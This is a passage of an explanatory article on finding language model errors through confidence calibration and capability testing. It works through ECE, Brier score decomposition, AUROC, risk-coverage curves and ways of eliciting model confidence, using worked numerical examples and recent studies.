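# Confidence calibration and capability testing as ways to find where language models make errors

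## What does it mean to diagnose a language model by its behaviour?

Diagnosing a language model by its behaviour means finding where it makes errors by studying its inputs and outputs, without examining the computation in between. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They produce fluent text whether or not its content is true, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer can't rely on clumsy wording to spot an error. Researchers call a fluent but false or unsupported statement a hallucination. Behavioural diagnosis looks for errors in two ways. Confidence methods estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and check whether wrong answers get lower estimates than right ones. Capability tests divide the model's work into kinds of task, such as handling negation or comparing dates, and measure how often the model fails at each.

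### From a prompt to an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign 0.80 to "Canberra" and 0.15 to "Sydney", and spread the remaining 0.05 over tens of thousands of other tokens. The software that runs the model then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. When this loop stops, the added tokens form the answer.

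*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hallucination detection methods, starts from the same description, in which the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. One prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, and each probability applies to a particular wording. "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" make the same claim but have separate probabilities, so a low probability for one of them may reflect only the number of ways to phrase the answer.

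A language model computes its probabilities from the prompt using a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units and the connections between them. The strengths of these connections are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how such a network transforms its input, layer by layer, into more abstract representations. In a language model, these representations are long lists of numbers, one list for each token at each layer. Researchers call these lists hidden states. A chatbot's user never sees them, but anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record them.

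Developers train a model in two broad phases. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions of the next token in an enormous body of text. The result, called a base model, continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on selected examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer. They also reward correct results in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them. Many recent models also learn in this phase to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer.

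Post-training matters for diagnosis because it changes the model's token probabilities. A base model's probabilities estimate how a text is likely to continue, while a finished assistant's also reflect what its developers rewarded. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models assess their own performance, points out that training on human feedback can alter these distributions and how they relate to the model's final output. A tester therefore cannot assume that a token probability of 0.80 means the model has an 80% chance of being right.

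### Why an average score does not locate errors

Developers usually report a model's quality as its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Suppose two models each answer 75% of 1,000 questions correctly. They may miss the same 250 questions, or they may have no errors in common, in which case exactly one model is right on half the test. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 60 questions and exactly one would be right on about 375. Both models score 75% in all three cases.

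Real models lie between the extremes. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models question by question on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines. Any two models with more than 60% accuracy gave different answers on 16 to 38% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level science questions, the range was 17 to 32%. These figures include questions that both models got wrong in different ways, so they somewhat overstate how much the models differ in which questions they answer correctly.

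There is also evidence that different models make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. This is consistent with Yang and Wang, because two models can fail on partly different questions and still tend to give the same wrong answer when both fail. Shared errors also make it unreliable to use one model to find another's mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used a model to judge others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked as correct the wrong answers that it shared with them.

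Where errors fall can matter more than how many there are. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study in which an annotator reads patients' records and marks those that mention a side effect. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of their statistical model. An annotator with 85.0% accuracy and random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. An annotator with 93.6% accuracy that missed side effects mainly in treated patients led to an estimate of 0.37, and one with 93.8% accuracy that missed them mainly in untreated patients led to 1.43. Both of the more accurate annotators led to estimates further from the true effect than the less accurate one did.

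An average score can also hide a model's reliance on a few strong subject areas, so *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes reporting benchmark scores with a measure of how evenly performance spreads across the benchmark's subjects. The score may also depend on wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares models across equivalent formulations of the same question, and finds that models scoring within three percentage points of one another on a set of school mathematics problems differ in how many problems they solve dependably. Models answered some questions correctly in the standard wording but failed on most of the alternatives, and for other questions the reverse was true.

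Some of the errors counted against a model are really faults in the benchmark. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined older benchmarks on which the models of the time scored nearly full marks, and separated the models' real mistakes from faults in the questions. On most of these benchmarks, wrong labels or badly posed questions caused the majority of errors, and on several they caused around nine in ten. Wrong labels may also explain part of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured, because two models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly are both marked wrong for the same answer.

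Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Beyond Accuracy* that a single aggregate score makes it hard to work out where a model fails and how to fix it. They proposed testing capabilities one at a time.

### Which answer, and which kind of task

Finding where a language model goes wrong can mean finding which individual answers are wrong or which kinds of task it does badly, and the two require different methods.

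To diagnose individual answers, a tester uses confidence, a number between 0 and 1 taken as the model's probability that its answer is right. The tester may ask the model for this number, calculate it from token probabilities, or ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree in meaning. None of these methods assumes that the model feels certain. The number can be called confidence only if it is related to accuracy.

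Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its average level (Liu and colleagues, following psychologists, use the term "metacognitive sensitivity"). A model can have either without the other. If it is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. If it reports 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, anyone who compares the numbers can pick out the errors, but a user who takes "95%" at face value will be badly misled. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the practical reason to care about calibration: without it, users may trust faulty outputs or doubt accurate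 ones.

Confidence also lets a model abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying "I don't know". Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that should refer a case to a doctor when the evidence conflicts, when key facts about the patient are missing, or when the question is outside its scope. Abstention complicates scoring. A model that answers only the easiest half of a test will look very accurate on that half, so its accuracy means little without the share of questions it declined. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues exclude abstentions and score detection methods only on answers that are either correct or hallucinated.

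A capability list helps testers find which kinds of task a model gets wrong. A capability is a task or skill that a model can be tested on, such as recognising that "not bad" is mild praise or keeping track of which of two events came first. The list describes the capabilities that matter for a particular use and includes test items for each. Testing the model on these items gives a failure rate for each capability.

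Suppose an accountant's office uses a model to answer questions about tax rules. If the model gives an answer with a confidence score of 0.55, the staff know to check it, but not what might be wrong with it. A capability test might show that the model fails on 40% of questions about rules that contain an exception beginning with "unless". The staff then know which sort of question needs care, and the developer knows what to work on, but neither can tell from the failure rate which answers are wrong. If the model misremembers one date in an area where it is usually reliable, a capability test would probably miss the error, and only a low confidence score could reveal it. But the score gives no warning when the model is wrong about an "unless" rule with 98% confidence, so the staff would have to rely on the test result.

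### What the tester can see

A tester's access to a model limits what they can measure. Li and colleagues sort the 16 detection methods in *OpenHalDet* into black-box, gray-box and white-box methods, according to how much access each one needs.

| Access | What the tester sees | What the tester can do | Where it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | Prompts and answers | Ask for a stated confidence, compare repeated answers, run capability tests | Any model |
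| Output probabilities (gray-box) | Also the probabilities of tokens | Calculate how probable the answer was | Open-weight models, some closed ones |
| Hidden states (white-box) | Also the numbers inside the network | Train a probe, or alter the states and see whether the answer changes | Open-weight models, and closed ones for their developers |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users of a closed model send prompts to the company's servers and get back only what the company chooses to return, which is increasingly just text. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tracked this change in models released up to March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step. GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned at most five, and only in some configurations. Google offered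 probabilities with Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. Anthropic never offered them for Claude. Testers without these probabilities can approximate them by asking the same question many times, but *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that this is less efficient than a measurement that needs only one pass through the model.

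A behavioural test uses text and, when available, output probabilities. An internal diagnostic reads or alters hidden states. The most common internal diagnostic is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the hidden states, such as whether the answer is wrong. Terminology varies. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence, calls methods based on token probabilities "white-box", on the grounds that they need access to the model's internals. But token probabilities are the network's output, the last thing it computes before the software picks a word, even when a company doesn't show them to customers. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, likewise group text and probabilities together as "output-side information".

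In the *OpenHalDet* comparison, which covers 17 datasets and open-weight models of the Llama and Qwen families, richer access to a model raised the best achievable performance but did not guarantee an improvement. Finding information inside a network also does not show that the network uses it properly in its answers. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes recognised the names of people and places very accurately from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model. When they tested versions of BERT that had been trained further to judge sentiment or spot duplicate questions, those versions made serious errors in handling names.

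### Where the two methods come from

Calibration comes from probability forecasting, especially weather forecasting. It should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, though one dry day does not prove such a forecast wrong. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts that researchers now apply to language models. Capability tests come from black-box testing in software engineering, which means checking a program's outputs for chosen inputs, function by function, without knowing its internal structure. Ribeiro and colleagues, citing a 1995 textbook by Boris Beizer, applied this idea to programs that process language. Software testers can usually work from a specification of what the program should do, but a general-purpose language model has no complete specification, so its testers must first decide which capabilities to test.

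## How is calibration measured, and what can a good score hide?

Measuring calibration or discrimination requires a confidence for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that most benchmarks already supply the judgement, because they come with an answer key or an automatic check. Long free-form answers are harder to score, since many different texts may be acceptable and one text may be partly right. The usual measures count every answer, even a partly right one, as either right or wrong.

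Two imaginary models show how much these measures can disagree. Each model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Model A gives 70% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 90% for 60 answers, 54 of them right, and 60% for the other 40, 16 of them right. Someone with time to check 40 answers by hand would find 24 of model B's 30 errors by checking its less confident answers. Model A's confidence doesn't help them choose which answers to check, and 40 picked at random would contain about 12 of its 30 errors.

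### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6, and plots one point for each bin, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model is less accurate than its confidence suggests. Model A has one point, on the diagonal at 0.7. Model B has one point on the diagonal at 0.9 and another below the diagonal, where confidence is 0.6 and accuracy is 0.4. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes, so a bin of three answers looks the same as a bin of three hundred.

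Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, accₖ the accuracy in that bin and confₖ its average confidence. Model A's ECE is 0. Model B's is 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.08. Model A has the better score, but only model B's confidence helps find errors. Like model A, any model can get an ECE of 0 by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes.

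Some benchmarks report root-mean-square calibration error instead, which squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ/N) × (accₖ − confₖ)² )

For model B, the RMS calibration error is √(0.4 × 0.2²), or about 0.126. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, which suits applications where a badly wrong confidence does much more harm than a slightly wrong one. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, uses this measure, following the earlier test Humanity's Last Exam. With the same bins, RMS calibration error is never smaller than ECE and usually larger, so comparing one model's RMS error with another model's ECE is not very informative.

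Both measures discard the direction of each gap. Suppose model B had given 20% confidence, instead of 60%, for the 40 answers of which it got 40% right. The gap in that bin would still be 0.2 and the ECE still 0.08, but the model would now be too cautious. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* therefore reports overconfidence separately, using a definition from psychology:

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

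Model B's average confidence is 0.78, so its overconfidence is 0.08. The cautious version's average confidence is 0.62, so its overconfidence is −0.08. This measure can also hide miscalibration, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. If model B had given 80% for its 60 better answers and 55% for the other 40, its average confidence would be 0.70 and its overconfidence zero, but its ECE would rise to 0.12.

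### How bins and sample size change the ECE

The same cancellation can happen inside a bin. For that last version of model B, a tester who put all the answers between 50% and 100% confidence into one bin would find that average confidence and accuracy were both 0.70. The tester would then report an ECE of 0, while narrower bins would reveal the 0.12. But if the bins are too narrow, each contains few answers, and its accuracy depends heavily on luck.

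Chance alone can produce a sizeable ECE. A model may really have a 70% chance of being right whenever it gives 70% confidence, but on a fresh set of 100 questions it will seldom get exactly 70 right. On average, its accuracy will differ from 0.70 by about 0.037. If its confidences vary slightly around 70% and the tester sorts them into ten bins of ten answers each, the expected ECE rises to about 0.11. That is higher than model B's 0.08, even though this model is perfectly calibrated. Chance deviations above and below the true accuracy both increase ECE because it adds up absolute distances. *V-ECE* (2026) identifies a related cause, which is that the standard method uses the same data to estimate each bin's accuracy and to measure the gap.

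Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real image classifier. They ran a million simulations, each with 200 answers and 15 bins of equal width, and the measured ECE was systematically well above zero. For models that were not perfectly calibrated, the standard calculation could come out too high or too low, and the best number of bins grew with the number of answers. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width.

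These errors can affect decisions. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose between three ways of correcting the confidences of ten image classifiers. Standard ECE chose the same method as their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers. A version that kept adding bins as long as accuracy rose from each bin to the next did so for seven. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) derives an upper limit on the number of bins for a related problem, testing whether forecasts of continuous quantities are calibrated. In an example with 5,000 forecasts and a rapidly varying error, the limit is 303 bins. Calibration errors cancel out within bins when there are far fewer than this, and chance variation hides them when there are far more.

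Researchers have no standard way of forming bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, put 100 predictions in each bin, *AssertBench* (2025) put 50, and *TCSAlgBench*, which has 398 problems, put 40. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* used ten bins of equal width plus an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence, to separate complete certainty from high confidence. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) used a smoothed form of ECE that has no bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) argued that ECE was too flawed to evaluate methods for improving calibration. A small difference in ECE between two models therefore means little unless the tester used the same bins and a large sample for both.

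### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each confidence directly with the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared differences:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is its outcome. A lower score is better. Model A's squared difference is 0.09 for each of its 70 right answers and 0.49 for each of its 30 wrong ones, which averages 0.21. Model B scores 0.166, so it ranks above Model A on the Brier score but below it on ECE.

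The expected squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is smallest when the model gives its true chance of being right. If that chance is q and the model gives confidence p, the expected squared difference is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so the sum is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE isn't one, which is why a model can get a perfect ECE by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

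In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets them out and gives a short derivation:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × (accₖ − confₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × (accₖ − acc)²

uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc)

Each k now stands for one distinct value of confidence, and acc is the accuracy over all the answers. Reliability is a penalty, despite its name, and equals the square of the RMS calibration error. For model B it is 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each level of confidence departs from the overall accuracy. For model B it is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.06. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models. Model B's score is therefore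 0.016 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.166. Model A's reliability and resolution are both 0, so its score is 0.21.

Siegert's derivation gives each part a practical meaning. Suppose a tester corrects model B by replacing each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, so that 90% stays as it is and 60% becomes 40%. The Brier score falls from 0.166 to 0.150. This fall of 0.016 is the reliability term, the amount that miscalibration added to model B's score. Resolution is the corrected score's improvement over the score from always giving the overall accuracy, as model A does. That improvement is 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06, and it comes from model B's ability to separate better answers from worse ones.

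The three parts add up exactly to the Brier score only when all answers in a group have the same confidence. Grouping different confidence values into one bin leaves a small remainder. The Brier score also depends heavily on accuracy. A model that gets 95% of its answers right and always gives 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475, much better than model B's, although its resolution is zero. A tester who compares models of different accuracy therefore needs the separate parts or a direct measure of discrimination.

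### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC measures discrimination by itself. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: someone draws one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and you bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you would win, with a tie counting as half a win:

AUROC = P(right answer ranks higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Model B's 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 60%. In 16 × 6 = 96 pairs, the confidences are reversed. The remaining 708 pairs are ties, and each counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79. All of model A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

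Because AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, model B would score the same 0.79 if it gave 9% and 6% instead of 90% and 60%. Researchers disagree about whether this is a strength. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC to ECE and the Brier score because models' stated confidences are often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers usefully. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, where people read the actual numbers. Which measure is appropriate depends on whether the user needs to rank answers or use the confidence values.

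A related measure, the risk-coverage curve, shows how the error rate changes when a model answers only the questions on which it is most confident. The tester ranks the answers by confidence, keeps the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on, and plots the error rate among the kept answers (the risk) against the share kept (the coverage). Model B has an error rate of 10% if it answers only the 60 questions on which it has 90% confidence, and 30% if it answers all 100. Model A has an expected error rate of 30% at every coverage, because it can only drop questions at random.

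*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with the best possible curve for a model of the same accuracy. A perfect ranking would put all 70 right answers first, so the error rate would stay at zero up to 70% coverage. Beyond that point, the answers would include errors, and accuracy at coverage c would be 0.7/c. At 80% coverage, the error rate would be 12.5%, compared with 22.5% for Model B if it picks at random among its answers with 60% confidence.

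The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, calculate it by averaging the error rates among the top 1, top 2, top 3 answers and so on:

area = (1/N) × Σᵢ (errors among the i most confident answers) / i

With ties in random order, model A's expected area is 0.30 and model B's is about 0.15, while a perfect ranking would give about 0.05. An error near the top of the ranking raises every later term in the sum, so confident errors increase the area most. AUROC doesn't give confident errors this extra weight, and a different model can score better on it. The area also depends on the model's overall accuracy, so a tester who wants to judge only the ranking can subtract the area that a perfect ranking would give.

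The reversal between models A and B also occurs with real models. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three sources of confidence and found that the one with the worst ECE had the highest resolution.

### Why recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidences after training, without changing the model itself. The best-known method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to classifiers in 2017. A classifier computes a score zⱼ for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

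pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₘ exp(zₘ/T)

A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, which lowers the model's confidence in its top answer. The tester chooses the T that makes the correct answers most probable on a separate set of questions. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. For a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, the method cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It did not help on a set of news articles where ECE was already below 1%.

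Temperature scaling also works on a confidence that the model states as a single number. Luo and colleagues treat a confidence p as the probability of "right" and 1 − p as the probability of "wrong", which gives a new confidence of

p′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(1/T))

A higher p always gives a higher p′, so every answer keeps its place in the ranking. Luo and colleagues applied this formula to a model answering medical exam questions, whose stated confidences ranged from 50% to 100%. The best T, about 47.9, compressed them to between about 50% and 62%. Such a large correction means the original confidences were far too high. The risk-coverage curve did not change, so after recalibration the model was no better at choosing which questions to leave to a person.

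The formula can't always correct the level of confidence either. It moves confidences towards or away from 50%, but never across it, so no temperature can correct the 60% that model B gives to answers that are right 40% of the time. The best T for its 100 answers is about 1.12, which changes 90% to 88% and 60% to 59%. Overconfidence falls from 0.08 to 0.06, but ECE rises slightly, to 0.09, because the 90% was already correct. Histogram binning, an older method that Guo and colleagues also tested, replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. It would change model B's 60% to 40% and bring its ECE on these answers to 0, though on new questions the match would be only approximate. Model B's AUROC would stay at 0.79, because 90% is still higher than 40%.

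Temperature scaling on the scores for three or more options can change how questions rank by confidence, because the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other options. Suppose a model gives the three options of one question probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, and those of another 0.51, 0.489 and 0.001. With a T of 2, confidence in the first question's top answer falls from 0.55 to 0.44, and in the second's from 0.51 to 0.49. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but did little to improve the ranking. Better rankings required new information, such as features of the question or the combined outputs of several models.

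Recalibration can even improve ECE while destroying a good ranking. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took a widely used image classifier and replaced all its confidences with one number, its accuracy on a separate set of 10,000 images. This turns any model into model A. On 40,000 test images, the classifier's ECE was 0.094 before any correction, 0.026 after temperature scaling and 0.0018 after the replacement. But a version of the Brier score that covers every category improved from 0.227 to 0.220 with temperature scaling and worsened to 0.275 with the replacement. Accuracy was the same in all three cases, so a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE, as several influential ones have, would have ranked the useless confidences first.

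Calibration still helps users choose which answers to accept. If a model is well calibrated, a user who accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence can expect an error rate of no more than 20%, without testing the model first. Otherwise, the user has to find a suitable threshold by testing the model on questions with known answers. Luo and colleagues did this with 1,272 medical questions, looking for the lowest confidence above which at least 75% of the answers were right. Even a well-calibrated model needs good discrimination to answer many questions at a low error rate.

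### Which measure answers which question

| Diagnostic question | Measure | Model A | Model B | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is confidence too high or too low on average? | Overconfidence | 0 | 0.08 | Gaps in opposite directions |
| Does 80% confidence mean 80% right? | ECE, with a reliability diagram | 0 | 0.08 | Confidence that is the same for right and wrong answers |
| Are some of the gaps large? | RMS calibration error | 0 | 0.126 | The same, and the direction of the gaps |
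| How close is each confidence to the outcome? | Brier score | 0.21 | 0.166 | Whether accuracy, calibration or discrimination is responsible |
| Do right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones? | AUROC | 0.5 | 0.79 | Confidence that is too high or too low throughout |
| How many errors remain if the model answers only 60% of the questions? | Error rate at 60% coverage | 30% | 10% | What happens at other coverages |

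AUROC or the risk-coverage curve is the better place to start when looking for wrong answers. ECE and overconfidence matter more when people or other programs will act on the model's confidence scores. All of these measures describe a whole set of answers, so a model that is well calibrated over a test may still be badly calibrated on one kind of task within it.

Developers could report most of these figures with little extra work, since they already score their models on thousands of questions with known answers, but few do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 included them and described how training on human feedback had affected the model's calibration.

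## How is a model's confidence obtained, and how far does the method change the reading?

Testers can obtain a model's confidence in several ways, which may give widely different numbers for the same answer. The methods also differ in the kind of access they need and how much they cost to run.

| Method | What the tester does | Access needed | Cost beyond the answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Output probabilities | Almost none |
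| P(True) | Shows the model an answer and reads the probability it gives to "True" | Output probabilities | One short prompt |
| P(IK) | Trains an extra output to predict whether the model will answer correctly | Weights | Training on questions with known answers |
| Stated confidence | Asks for a number or a phrase | Text | A few tokens or one short prompt |
| Answer or pass | Sets a penalty for wrong answers and lets the model decline | Text | One prompt for each penalty |
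| Sampling agreement | Asks the same question repeatedly and compares the meanings | Text | Often ten more answers, plus the comparisons |

### The probability of the answer's words

The cheapest method uses the token probabilities that the model has already computed. Every extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1, so long answers look less certain than short ones. Testers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the n token probabilities:

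answer probability = exp( (1/n) × Σᵢ log pᵢ )

This correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification, according to Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The corrected value also still depends on wording. Suppose a model has a 0.80 chance of replying "Canberra" when someone asks for Australia's capital. It could also reply "It is Canberra", with token probabilities of 0.10, 0.90 and 0.85. The product is 0.077 and the corrected value is 0.42. The second reply looks about half as certain as the first, mainly because the model rarely begins with "It".

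Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem if the model sees the options and replies with a letter, because each answer is then a single token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested this format on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. These were mostly base models, and post-training tends to raise confidence.

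### Asking the model to judge an answer

P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then used a second prompt to show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer was true or false. They took the probability of "True" as the measure. Larger models judged their answers better, and results also improved when the prompt first showed several of the model's other attempts. The probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included examples of answers already marked true or false, and less so without them. The models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, which made the task harder.

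P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it gives any answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network and trained that output on questions with known answers. The target for each question was the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct. Because the output is computed from the network's hidden states, P(IK) is an internal diagnostic rather than a behavioural test.

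After training on trivia alone, P(IK) still helped to separate the mathematics and programming questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, although it was poorly calibrated on them. It rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint. The extra output might simply learn which questions are hard in general, rather than what this particular model knows. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so P(IK) at least partly reflects what the particular model knows.

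### Asking for a number

A tester can obtain stated confidence by asking the model for a percentage, or by offering a scale of phrases, such as "no chance" to "almost certain", and converting the chosen phrase to a number. Readings from different prompt formats may correlate only weakly. The model may also give nearly every answer the same number. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 31B for a confidence score from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro questions, and more than 98% of its scores were 100.

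Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compared stated confidence with answer probability on the same 7,227 trivia questions. Their main model, Gemma 3 27B, answered 75.5% correctly. The two measures separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for answer probability. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13 compared with 0.20. That advantage matters less if the tester has enough questions with known answers to recalibrate the probabilities.

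The two measures differed more in predicting what the model would do next. The researchers showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was correct. It said yes to 98% of its right answers but also to 68% of its wrong ones. These figures imply that roughly five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong.

The researchers then tried to predict whether the model would accept or reject its own answer. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that an accepted answer scores higher than a rejected one. Answer probability alone achieved 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832. Among wrong answers only, answer probability was no better than guessing, at 0.481, while stated confidence scored 0.737. Stated confidence therefore contains information beyond answer probability about whether the model will accept its answer.

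Kumaran found a similar pattern when models could withdraw their answers. Each model answered a question and gave its confidence. In a separate prompt, it then saw its answer and chose whether to send it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without writing out their reasoning, answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.20 when models gave a number and 0.13 when they chose a phrase. The median difference for answer probabilities was only 0.02. Four reasoning models showed the same gap for stated confidence.

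This gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, if the model withdrew every answer below some level of stated confidence. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model withdrew its answer, but it barely predicted correctness. Answer probabilities may have done better here than in the trivia study because most of these questions were multiple-choice, where wording has no effect. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, in four models, answer probabilities also helped to predict abstention when stated confidence was already known, and vice versa.

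### The same answer from the model or from the user

Stated confidence and P(True) also depend on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested small and large versions of three open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and placed an answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. The model then judged how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of every question, so the answer placed in the model's turn was often one it would not have chosen.

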